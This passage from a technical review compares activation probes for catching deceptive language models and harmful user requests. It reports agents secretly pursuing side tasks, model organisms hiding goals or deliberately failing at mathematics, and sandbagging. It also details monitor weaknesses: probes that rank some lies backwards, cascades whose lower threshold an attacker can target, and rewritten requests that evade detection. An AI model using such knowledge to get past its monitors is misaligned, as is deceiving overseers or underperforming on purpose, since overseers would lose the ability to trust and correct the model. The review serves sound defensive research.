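The two-dimensional projection keeps only one direction for truth and one for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Repeated projection trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the activations, then repeats the process. The follow-up probe is a logistic regression on the activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with "No" filled in as the answer. The ceiling probe is also a logistic regression, trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half.

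The averages are near chance because they combine good results on some lies with reversed results on others. Logistic regression did fairly well on false self-descriptions but ranked denials of hazardous knowledge mostly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.13. The original Liars' Bench study got 0.12 on the same kind of lie with a different model, so the reversal is unlikely to be specific to Mistral. The direction that separates lies from honest answers in DolusChat evidently scores these denials as less deceptive than honest answers. Adding a quadratic term does not push training to correct this, because none of the training examples penalise the mistake.

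The ceiling probe is linear and reached 0.93, so the form of the function is not the limit. It differs from the first five detectors in its input, though, because it reads tokens from the follow-up question and they read the response. The follow-up probe is a closer comparison because it has the same form as the ceiling probe and reads the same kind of activation. It was trained on different data and averaged 0.41.

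The ceiling is still generous, because a probe trained on half of a test set can use cues specific to that set. It is lowest on the wrong-answer set, where Cooney and colleagues found many doubtful labels.

When Moustafa and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-27B, the probe forms ranked differently. The quadratic probe averaged about 0.55 and logistic regression 0.50. Most of the difference came from denied knowledge, where the quadratic probe scored 0.54 and logistic regression 0.35. The ceiling was also lower, at 0.77. They also tried giving logistic regression features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 131,072. Using these features instead of the raw activations did not help.

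No choice of which kinds of lie to include in the training data was consistently best. Training on all three kinds together was never the best choice on any test set, which suggests that a mixture does not always generalise better. But the researchers tested this only with logistic regression, and they did no significance tests. A thousand examples is also a harsh test for a large probe, since it leaves most of the probe's parameters poorly determined.

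Recall is even less informative here than the AUROCs. At the earlier layer, the follow-up probe flagged every false self-description at the default threshold, but its AUROC was 0.54, so it must also have flagged at least 45% of the honest answers.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that generalisation is the obstacle. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a condition as complicated as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm that lacks the key. A large probe can memorise which training inputs met the condition, but it cannot predict which new ones will without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. The paper concludes that nonlinear probes would mainly overfit more, though they may succeed where the condition is simpler. I would put less weight on the worst case than the paper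 does, because a model that acts on such a condition has to compute it, and a probe that finds the stored result doesn't need to compute it again.

### A dataset 150 times as large

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gave larger probes a fairer chance. Their target is the knowing falsehood. Let $r$ be the model's final response, $\mathcal{S}(r)$ the statements it asserts, and $C$ everything that came before it, including any written reasoning. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model $M$ if

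$$\text{for some } s \in \mathcal{S}(r), \quad \mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

which means that the model believes, in that context, that at least one of the statements is false. A falsehood is contextual if it contradicts clear evidence in the transcript, such as the output of a tool, and introspective otherwise. The probes learned almost entirely from contextual falsehoods, and part of the study tests whether they also catch introspective ones.

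The 163,016 transcripts fall into 28 families. About three quarters extend a conversation from an existing dataset with a question about it, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a one-word answer. The label applies to that last answer:

| First response | Answer to the question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Yes | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

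The label depends on whether the first response and the word "Yes" match, so neither alone determines it. As with belief and assertion, a linear probe can succeed only if the monitored model has already made that comparison.

The remaining families include deception games, transcripts in which a model lied under instruction or pressure, and cases where an assistant misreports its earlier tool calls. An audit estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and for most of the monitored models, every transcript came from another model.

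In use, the researchers append a question and score the transcript twice, once with each answer filled in:

$$\text{contrast} = s(\text{transcript} + \text{lying answer}) - s(\text{transcript} + \text{truthful answer})$$

Which answer is a lie depends on the question. A misbehaving agent asked "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" would be lying if it answered "No". Subtracting one score from the other removes anything the context adds equally to both, such as an increase caused by an unusual topic.

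### Four probes, from linear to a small transformer

The study compares the four six-layer monitors whose parameter counts appear in the first section. The linear probe and the 256-unit network read one token, while the covariance probe and the small transformer read the last user and assistant turns. When a follow-up question is appended, those turns contain only the question and its short answer, so even these two probes read at most a few dozen tokens.

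On held-out transcripts from the same 28 families, capacity made a large difference. For Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model in the study, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.925 and the network 0.956, both averaged over separate layers. The covariance probe reached 0.997 and the transformer 0.998. Some of the gap may reflect tuning. Every probe did best at the highest learning rate tried, and the researchers think a wider search would improve the two single-token probes.

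Most of that advantage disappeared when the probes monitored agents in SHADE-Arena, the set of environments with hidden side tasks. On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the covariance probe and the transformer reached 0.98, the network 0.94 and the linear probe 0.89. The long-span probes also did better on Kimi K3 in BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks. They scored 0.97 to 0.99 whichever follow-up question the researchers used, while the single-token probes scored 0.73 to 0.85.

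Similar AUROCs can still hide big differences at thresholds a developer could afford. On Qwen3.5-397B, at a 1% false-positive rate, the network flagged 21.8% of the steps from the start of the side task onwards, the transformer 50.3% and the covariance probe 73.0%. No probe won consistently, though, as the recall on four other models shows (in per cent, again at a 1% false-positive rate):

| Monitored model | Linear | Network | Covariance | Transformer |
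|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

The linear probe did best on Nemotron-3 Ultra and worst on Kimi K3, two of the most capable models in the study. With only 14 scenarios per model, some of these reversals may be due to chance. A developer choosing a probe for a new model would have to test several, because neither the AUROC nor the result on another model predicts how the probes will rank.

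These figures also depend on thresholds set on the test environments. With a threshold carried over from the training data, a probe could rank cases almost perfectly and still miss most lies. The researchers asked models developed in China about politically sensitive topics and compared truthful answers with false ones. On Kimi K3, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest answers, the covariance probe and the transformer caught every false answer, while the network caught 43% and the linear probe 17%. None of the four flagged an honest answer. Here a new threshold would help the smaller probes more than extra capacity would.

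The size of the monitored model mattered more than the size of the probe. The covariance probe's recall in SHADE-Arena was 14.0% on Qwen3.5-2B and 74.7% on Qwen3.5-27B. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on prompted lies across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four also worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

### More rows, and more kinds of rows

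Training on the full 152,980 transcripts instead of 39,000 raised the SHADE-Arena AUROC for all four probes on all three large models, and the confidence interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of the twelve cases. Most of the gains were small. On Qwen3.5-397B, the linear probe gained 0.003 and the transformer probe gained 0.010, which fits the expectation that more flexible probes make more use of extra data.

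On Kimi K3, the network's AUROC rose by 0.175, while no other combination gained more than 0.026. Hollinsworth and colleagues used network settings from a search on a Qwen model, and those settings ranked only sixth of 32 when the search was repeated on Kimi K3. The network's results on Kimi K3 are therefore weak evidence of what nonlinearity can do.

The researchers trained 640 more probes to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, holding the number of transcripts fixed and changing the number of families they came from. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one often raised the AUROC, by up to 0.049. With 39,000, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 3,000, the results varied too much between random draws to show whether variety helped. Such variation may explain why Moustafa and colleagues, with 1,000 examples,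 saw no clear benefit from mixing kinds of lie.

I suspect variety matters more than these numbers suggest. Most of the families, like the tests in SHADE-Arena, use a question about an earlier response. A single family may already teach the probe most of what it needs, which is to recognise a false answer to such a question.

### Input span or nonlinearity?

The long-span probes read more of the activations than the linear probe does, and they can also combine them nonlinearly. The study has no purely linear probe that reads many tokens, so it cannot completely separate the effects of these two differences, though three partial comparisons help.

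The linear probe and the network take their input from the same token at the same layers, so the difference in their performance comes from the network's nonlinearity, apart from any differences in tuning. The network's AUROC was 0.05 higher on Kimi K3, but at a 1% false-positive rate it did worse than the linear probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra.

The covariance probe and the transformer have the same span, but the transformer can also use token order. This gave no measurable benefit on Kimi K3, where both reached 0.98 and the covariance probe had slightly higher recall.

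On Kimi K3, the covariance probe caught about twice as many side-task steps as the six networks, even though it has 5.5 million parameters and they have 11.0 million in total. Unlike the networks, it reads the layers together, and it reads more tokens than they do. One or both of these differences must account for much of its advantage.

Another experiment also favours probes with a wider span. Researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, gave it a hint that changed its answer, and then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. With the written reasoning removed and a threshold carried over from the training data, neither the linear probe nor the network caught more than 42% of the lies on any model. The transformer caught 53–97% on most of the larger models, with false-positive rates of at most 7%. But on the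 two smallest models, the long-span probes flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest answers, so a wider span can make a monitor raise many false alarms where a linear probe would miss lies instead.

Nobody has explained why span matters so much on Kimi K3. Its chat template doesn't seem to be the reason. The template keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context, while the Qwen and Nemotron templates drop it by default, but long-span probes gained no advantage on Nemotron models when the researchers kept the reasoning there too.

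### Two verdicts on hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on the organism that promotes a fictional cloud provider and on seven of the belief-verified model organisms from the UK AI Security Institute, where detectors had done little better than chance in balanced accuracy. The transformer reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 on five of these eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails at mathematics.

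Part of the disagreement with Cooney and colleagues is about metrics, because their detectors also did better in AUROC than in balanced accuracy. The new results look less impressive at a fixed threshold too. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the transformer's median recall was 0.40, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.98}{2} = 0.69$$

The earlier "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.65. If anything, the comparison favors the transformer, because its threshold came from each model organism's own honest answers, while the earlier probe's came from ordinary harmless text.

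A difference remains even when both studies use AUROC. On a comparison designed to resemble the earlier one, the transformer's median was 0.94 and the "Did you lie?" probe's was 0.75. That probe read one token at one layer and was trained on questions about which country a city is in. To find out how much its size had limited it, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested single-layer linear probes trained on their own large dataset. These probes' medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, the new data and other differences in method added about 0.11, and moving from the linear probe to the transformer added roughly 0.08 more. At the worst layer, the transformer accounted for the entire gain.

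This is the strongest evidence in either study that a bigger probe detects hidden goals better, but the monitored model's written reasoning was still in the context, and the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal. A probe that reads the whole turn may partly be detecting that admission. When they removed the reasoning and appended "Did you respond truthfully?", the advantage disappeared. The medians over all eight organisms were 0.90 for the linear probe, 0.89 for the network, 0.90 for the covariance probe and 0.91 for the transformer. Averaging the linear probe over six layers probably helped it match the others. The question may also reduce the need to read a long span by getting the model to gather the evidence at one token.

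A far simpler detector with no trained parameters did as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91. To compute this self-report, the researchers took the model's next-word probabilities after the same question and subtracted the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". Even when the model would deny its goal in its answer, it gave "No" relatively more probability after a lie than after an honest answer. In both sets of agent environments, however, the best trained probe on each of the three largest models flagged more side-task steps than the self-report did at a 1% false-positive rate.

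Larger probes did not fix the poor detection on the mathematics organism, where all four probes had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64. The transformer's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the previous turn contained a mathematics question and the organism's deliberately wrong answer. The organism may not have represented its hidden goal when asked about it without this context.

### How many directions does deception take?

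One argument for larger probes is that deception isn't a single thing inside a model. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. They then removed the classifier's direction $w$ from every activation,

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w$$

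trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. It took about 20 rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 on two larger models.

The number of rounds overstates the number of separate signals, and dozens of rounds could come from a handful of directions or even one. If there is only one true direction, but each classifier learns it imperfectly and ends up at a 60° angle to what remains of it, removing the classifier's direction removes only a quarter of the remaining signal's squared length. After ten rounds about 6% is left, and later classifiers will do worse as the signal gets fainter.

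Better evidence comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which compared probes trained on falsehoods about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and on several kinds of lie. Linear probes transferred well between most of these but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The angle between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data ($R^2 = 0.98$). The study concludes that some directions are general, some are shared by a few domains, and some are specific to one. It also found that training a language model to be a chat assistant moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other types.

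If there are general directions, a developer could try to restrict the probe to them. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tried this with a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, training the probe only on role-playing scenarios. It kept the top 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. A search then added these components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the result on some labelled target examples. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data.

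| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activation entries | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 13–15 components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100 components, trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe with about 15 weights thus came close to one trained on the target data, and did far better than the probe that could use every entry of the activations. Choosing the same number of components by how much they varied, or by how heavily the original probe weighted them, worked much worse, so using fewer dimensions helped only when they were the right ones. Identifying those components required either target labels, which a developer facing an unknown form of deception won't have, or a language model to read the examples, which helped little on sandbagging. These results come from one small model and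 one training set.

### One general detector or several targeted ones

Natarajan and colleagues argue instead that, because deception varies, an organisation should decide which kinds it fears and train a probe for each. Their main evidence is that choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean AUROC much more than replacing the standard probe with any single alternative did.

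In deployment, a developer can't wait to see which probe scores best before choosing one. The paper therefore generated test data for each of its 16 types of deception and checked how well the probe made for each type detected it. That probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the standard probe for 12. Matching the probe to the type therefore helped, but unevenly, and for several types many of the probes did well. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85, so a developer may need far fewer than 16 probes.

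Using several targeted linear probes also adds capacity, because flagging a case when any probe exceeds its threshold is a nonlinear rule. This can catch many more lies than a single linear probe. Suppose that each of 16 equally common kinds of deception shifts the activations by five standard deviations along its own direction, and that the noise in different directions is independent. A single linear probe trained on all of them gives the 16 directions equal weight. For each lie, it adds up the noise from all 16 directions but the signal from only one, so it catches about 14% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Sixteen separate probes, with thresholds strict enough that together they flag 1% of harmless cases, catch about 96%. For a model with $d = 5{,}120$, they need about 82,000 parameters, far fewer than the 256-unit network.

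Real directions overlap, which reduces this advantage. If some of them oppose each other, as they seem to on Liars' Bench, a single linear probe does even worse because their contributions cancel. Moustafa and colleagues suggest training specialised probes and adding a gate that chooses which to use for each input. But the gate would have to recognise the kind of situation, and it could fail on unfamiliar inputs just as a probe does. Running every probe on each input avoids this problem, but each probe then needs a stricter threshold.

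The main evidence for one general detector comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. They trained each type of probe on a single broad dataset, and it then detected sabotage by agents, political falsehoods and denials of hidden goals. Even their linear probe, with one direction per layer, did well on most of these. That would be surprising if every kind of deception needed its own detector.

I think the follow-up question resolves much of the conflict. Natarajan and colleagues' probes read the response itself, where a bluff and an omission may look quite different. With a question appended, the probe only has to detect a false answer about what came before, at the same place in every transcript. The question isn't enough by itself, since the follow-up probe on Liars' Bench averaged 0.41 after a thousand training examples.

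Such uniformity can also make a detector look more general than it is. In *Rift* (2026), a linear probe trained on lies about history, geography or science detected lies about the other two subjects with an AUROC of 1.000 in every case. But all the lies followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

As a compromise, a developer can aim one general probe at a particular threat by rewording its question. On BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" with the more specific "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?". The specific question raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 on the largest Qwen and Nemotron models, and by up to 0.12 on Kimi K3, where the linear probe gained the most. Rewording the question requires no new training data, but the developer has to know what to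 ask about.

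## Capacity in deployed misuse monitors

AI companies already run activation probes on live traffic to detect harmful requests from users, rather than deception by the model. The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's January 2026 work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed probes that now run in Gemini products.

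Misuse is an easier target than deception. Security experts can label a request by reading it, without establishing what the model believes. It also doesn't matter whether the probe finds the answer in the model's activations or computes it itself, since the request is harmful either way. Results on misuse are therefore weak evidence about whether a probe can detect lies. They are more useful for two practical problems that any monitor of long transcripts faces: finding a few telling tokens among hundreds of thousands, and running a large monitor only on the cases that need one.

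### From token scores to one score

A probe that reads a whole text has to turn many activations into a single score, a step called pooling. With $h_t$ as the activation at token $t$ of $n$, mean pooling gives every token the same weight:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w^\top h_t$$

Attention pooling replaces the equal weights with learned ones, as in the attention probe of the first section. In the Gemini probes, a network with two layers of 100 units first turns each activation into a vector $y_t$. Each attention head $k$ has its own query $q_k$ and value $v_k$, and the probe sums the heads' weighted averages.

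A hard maximum keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$s_{\text{max}} = \sum_k \max_t\, v_k^\top y_t$$

A rolling window is a compromise between the last two. The probe takes the attention-weighted average over every run of $m$ consecutive tokens (ten by default) and keeps the highest. For one head,

$$s_{\text{window}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

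Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score $+5$ each, every other token scores $-1$, and the probe flags any text with a pooled score above zero. Suppose also that attention gives each harmful token $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of an ordinary one. In the last column of the table, the text is harmless, but one token with ordinary weight happens to score $+5$.

| Pooling | Request in 100 tokens | Request in 10,000 | Request in 900,000 | Harmless, 900,000 |
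|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.96 | 1.56 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Hard maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Best ten-token window | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

The mean misses the harmful request at 10,000 tokens. Attention also misses it once the text is long enough, because the combined weight of the 50 harmful tokens stays fixed while the weight of the other tokens grows with the length of the text. The hard maximum never misses the request, but a single harmless token that scores above zero triggers a false alarm, and longer texts contain more of these tokens. If one harmless token in a million scores above zero, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of a false alarm. The window avoids a false alarm from an isolated high-scoring token because the neighbouring tokens' scores outweigh it.

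Short windows suit short signals, but some signals are spread across a whole conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) introduced the rolling-window probe with plain averages, but found that it did worse than mean or attention pooling on their own task. They wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, and the stakes often depended on the whole conversation. Deception could be brief or extended, since an agent might slip one false sentence into a long report or mislead a user gradually over many turns.

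### What pooling changed for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. They tested the probes on requests surrounded by large amounts of code, in inputs of up to about a million tokens. Their weighted test error combines the rates of false alarms and missed attacks over nine test sets, and gives by far the most weight to false alarms in ordinary traffic.

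| Monitor | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long ordinary traffic | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Hard maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
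| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The running average comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. The developer trains a linear probe with mean pooling as usual. In use, the probe averages each new token's score with the previous running score, and reports the highest value the running score reaches. This adds no weights to the probe, yet the share of long attacks it missed on Gemini fell from 99% to under 2%. However, it wrongly flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the mean-pooled version.

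The rolling-window probe also uses only kinds of parameters that the attention probe has, but it missed 3% of long attacks, while the attention probe missed 88%. So most of the improvement on long inputs came from how the probes combined token scores rather than from a wider range of functions at each token. The attention probe could also handle long inputs if its training data included long examples, but this raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations of million-token inputs do not fit in the training chips' memory.

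The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes is harder to interpret because the attention probe adds both a small network and learned weights, and the linear baseline may have been poorly trained. On other classification datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a standard logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. The team attributes the lower score to training settings tuned for much larger probes.

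The ranking also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Kramár and colleagues state weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, but their published errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the last three monitors in the table would still be the best, but the running-average probe would have a lower weighted error than the mean-pooled one (8.5% versus 12.3%). When the team cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth, the ordinary attention probe had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.94% versus 1.32%), even though it missed 92% of long attacks.

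The random seed used in training also mattered, because the seed with the lowest validation error was often far from the best on the test data. The attention probe that the team kept had a test error of 3.5%, but the best of its 100 seeds had an error of 1.8%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The team could have identified that seed only from the test data, so better validation data might have helped as much as a better design.

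None of these monitors holds up well against deliberate attack. When a language model rewrote harmful requests to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Cascades

A developer does not have to choose one size of monitor for every case. In a cascade, a small probe scores everything and a large model judges only the cases the probe is unsure about. With two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ on the probe's score $s$, the verdict is

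$$\begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the large model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

If a share $f$ of cases goes to the large model, the average cost per case is

$$C = C_{\text{probe}} + f \cdot C_{\text{large}}$$

and the probe's share of this is tiny. The selected Gemini probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

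The two thresholds affect different cases, so a developer can adjust them separately. Kramár and colleagues start by sending every case to the large model. They then return cases to the probe from the bottom or top of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per call saved. On Gemini, the best cascade sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything. However, if all prompts cost the same, sending 8% of them would cut the cost only about 12-fold. An appendix puts the share at about 3%, which fits the reported saving better. The error bars are wide enough that the cascade may not actually be more accurate, but the saving is much too large to be noise.

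A cascade, in which a probe passes some cases to a language model, can outperform the stronger of the two classifiers because they make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. This improved on the probe even when the language model was the weaker classifier. Alone, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, and the best language model caught 55%. But a probe used as a first filter can run at a false-positive rate of 20% or more, because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

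The cascade's weak point is its lower threshold, because the large model never sees the cases that the probe confidently clears and so cannot catch any harmful ones among them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may need to fool only the small model. For deception, this failure would arise even without an attacker. A linear probe that scores an unfamiliar kind of lie as less deceptive than honest statements, as several did on Liars' Bench, would clear the cases that most need the large model's review.

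### Adding terms only when needed

Oldfield and colleagues built a cascade into a single probe. Their truncated polynomial classifier computes the linear score first and stops if the resulting probability of harm is below a threshold $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$. Otherwise it adds the quadratic term and checks again, continuing up to the fifth degree. On Gemma 3 27B, the linear part has 5,377 parameters and the full polynomial has about 1.4 million. With suitable thresholds, the cascade often did as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

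However, the full polynomial has only a small advantage to preserve. The study trained probes to recognise harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, and scored them from 0 to 100 using F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

| Monitored model | Validation F1, linear | Validation F1, fifth degree | Test F1, linear | Test F1, fifth degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
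| Qwen3 30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

On Qwen3, the higher terms added nearly two points on validation data drawn from the training set but almost nothing on the test set, as expected if they had mostly fitted features specific to the training data. But extra capacity does not always generalise worse. The higher terms helped more on ToxicChat, a dataset with a different standard of harm, where the share of harmless prompts flagged fell from 12.5% to 8.0% and recall rose slightly.

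The polynomial is easier to analyze than a neural network because a developer can compute how much each pair of activation entries contributed to a score. But Oldfield and colleagues concede that these contributions are spread over so many pairs that people can't readily interpret them. The polynomial also takes only the mean of a prompt's activations as input. In a very long prompt, averaging would dilute the signal to every term, and raising the degree would not restore it.

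### Anthropic's production probes

Anthropic instead uses a linear probe that reads every layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, an all-layer linear probe has about 188,000 weights. It needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, linear probes that read fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.

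The probe scores a conversation while the model is still writing, but each training label applies to the whole exchange. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe to call the harmless opening of a harmful exchange suspicious. To avoid this, the developers average the raw scores over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each position by

$$\omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{u} e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}$$

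where $\tau$ is now a temperature that controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores. Positions that the probe considers harmless barely count, so it can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm at any position gets a large weight and a large penalty. Both the averaging and the weighting improved the probe, and they worked best together.

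In production, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those cases the final score is

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers of different sizes did. Combining the probe with the text classifier also stopped more attacks in a fixed test set than combining the two text classifiers. During a month of trials on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single text classifier that reads everything. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

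There is weaker evidence that the system is also harder to break. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. They would have been expected to find 1.7 at the rate they found them in Anthropic's previous cascade, which had no probe. The probe greatly reduced the compute the defence needs without any sign of weakening it, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the defence improved.

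### When a more complex probe pays off

Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the available data, which suggests that a linear function could learn little more from that data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier tried raising capacity by retraining the last layers of the monitored model as a classifier. Retraining one layer worked as well as using a separate classifier that needed a quarter as much compute to run as the monitored model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance further.

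A probe with memory did benefit from more data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent probe at the company Reflection AI. It updates a fixed-size state at every token, so each score can depend on everything earlier in the session. The training data contained about a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. With 10,000 chunks, the recurrent probe was about as good as a network that scores each token separately, but it did better than that network as the data grew and was still improving at a million. The recurrent probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with about 660,000 for the per-token network, so its advantage came from memory rather than size.

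The advantage appeared on only one task. The table gives the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate for false-positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks | Whole sessions | Isolated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token network | 0.835 | 0.939 | 0.866 |
| Attention probe | 0.786 | 0.930 | 0.873 |
| Recurrent probe | 0.884 | 0.950 | 0.867 |
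| Kimi K3, reading text | 0.781 | 0.910 | 0.877 |

Memory helped the probe find where in a long session the harm occurred. It helped much less in deciding whether a session contained any harm, and it didn't help at all on isolated requests from an outside benchmark, where Kimi K3 did slightly better than all three probes. In the study's headline comparison, the recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. This slightly overstates the probe's advantage, because at those thresholds it also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, while Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%.

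Developers of misuse monitors can get a million labels by having a language model judge each chunk against a written policy. Deception labels are scarcer. The FAR.AI dataset, on which long-span probes beat linear probes for Kimi K3, has about a sixth as many labels.

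## Anomaly detection without examples of misbehaviour

An anomaly detector avoids the shortage of deception labels by using no deceptive examples. The developer collects cases in which they trust the monitored model's behaviour and fits a statistical description of the model's activations in those cases. The detector then flags any new case whose activations don't match that description.

Such a detector can't memorise one particular kind of deception, because it never sees any. In principle it could catch a lie of a kind nobody has thought of. For this to work, two things have to be true:

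- The trusted cases cover normal behaviour. If they don't, the detector flags harmless cases because they are new.
- Misbehaviour has an unusual internal cause that changes what the detector measures. If it doesn't, the detector misses it.

### The usual reason

In 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applied this idea to the vault and its diamond. In the trusted cases, the camera shows a diamond because a diamond is there. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the footage looks the same, but for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced its output for the usual reason. Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs instead, so it can flag an input that the model processes normally and miss an everyday input that the model processes in an unusual way.

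ARC hoped that this method would also catch a model that behaves well in training and later acts against its developers. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs vary. Once it acts against its developers, its answers would also vary with its strategy, a cause that was absent in training.

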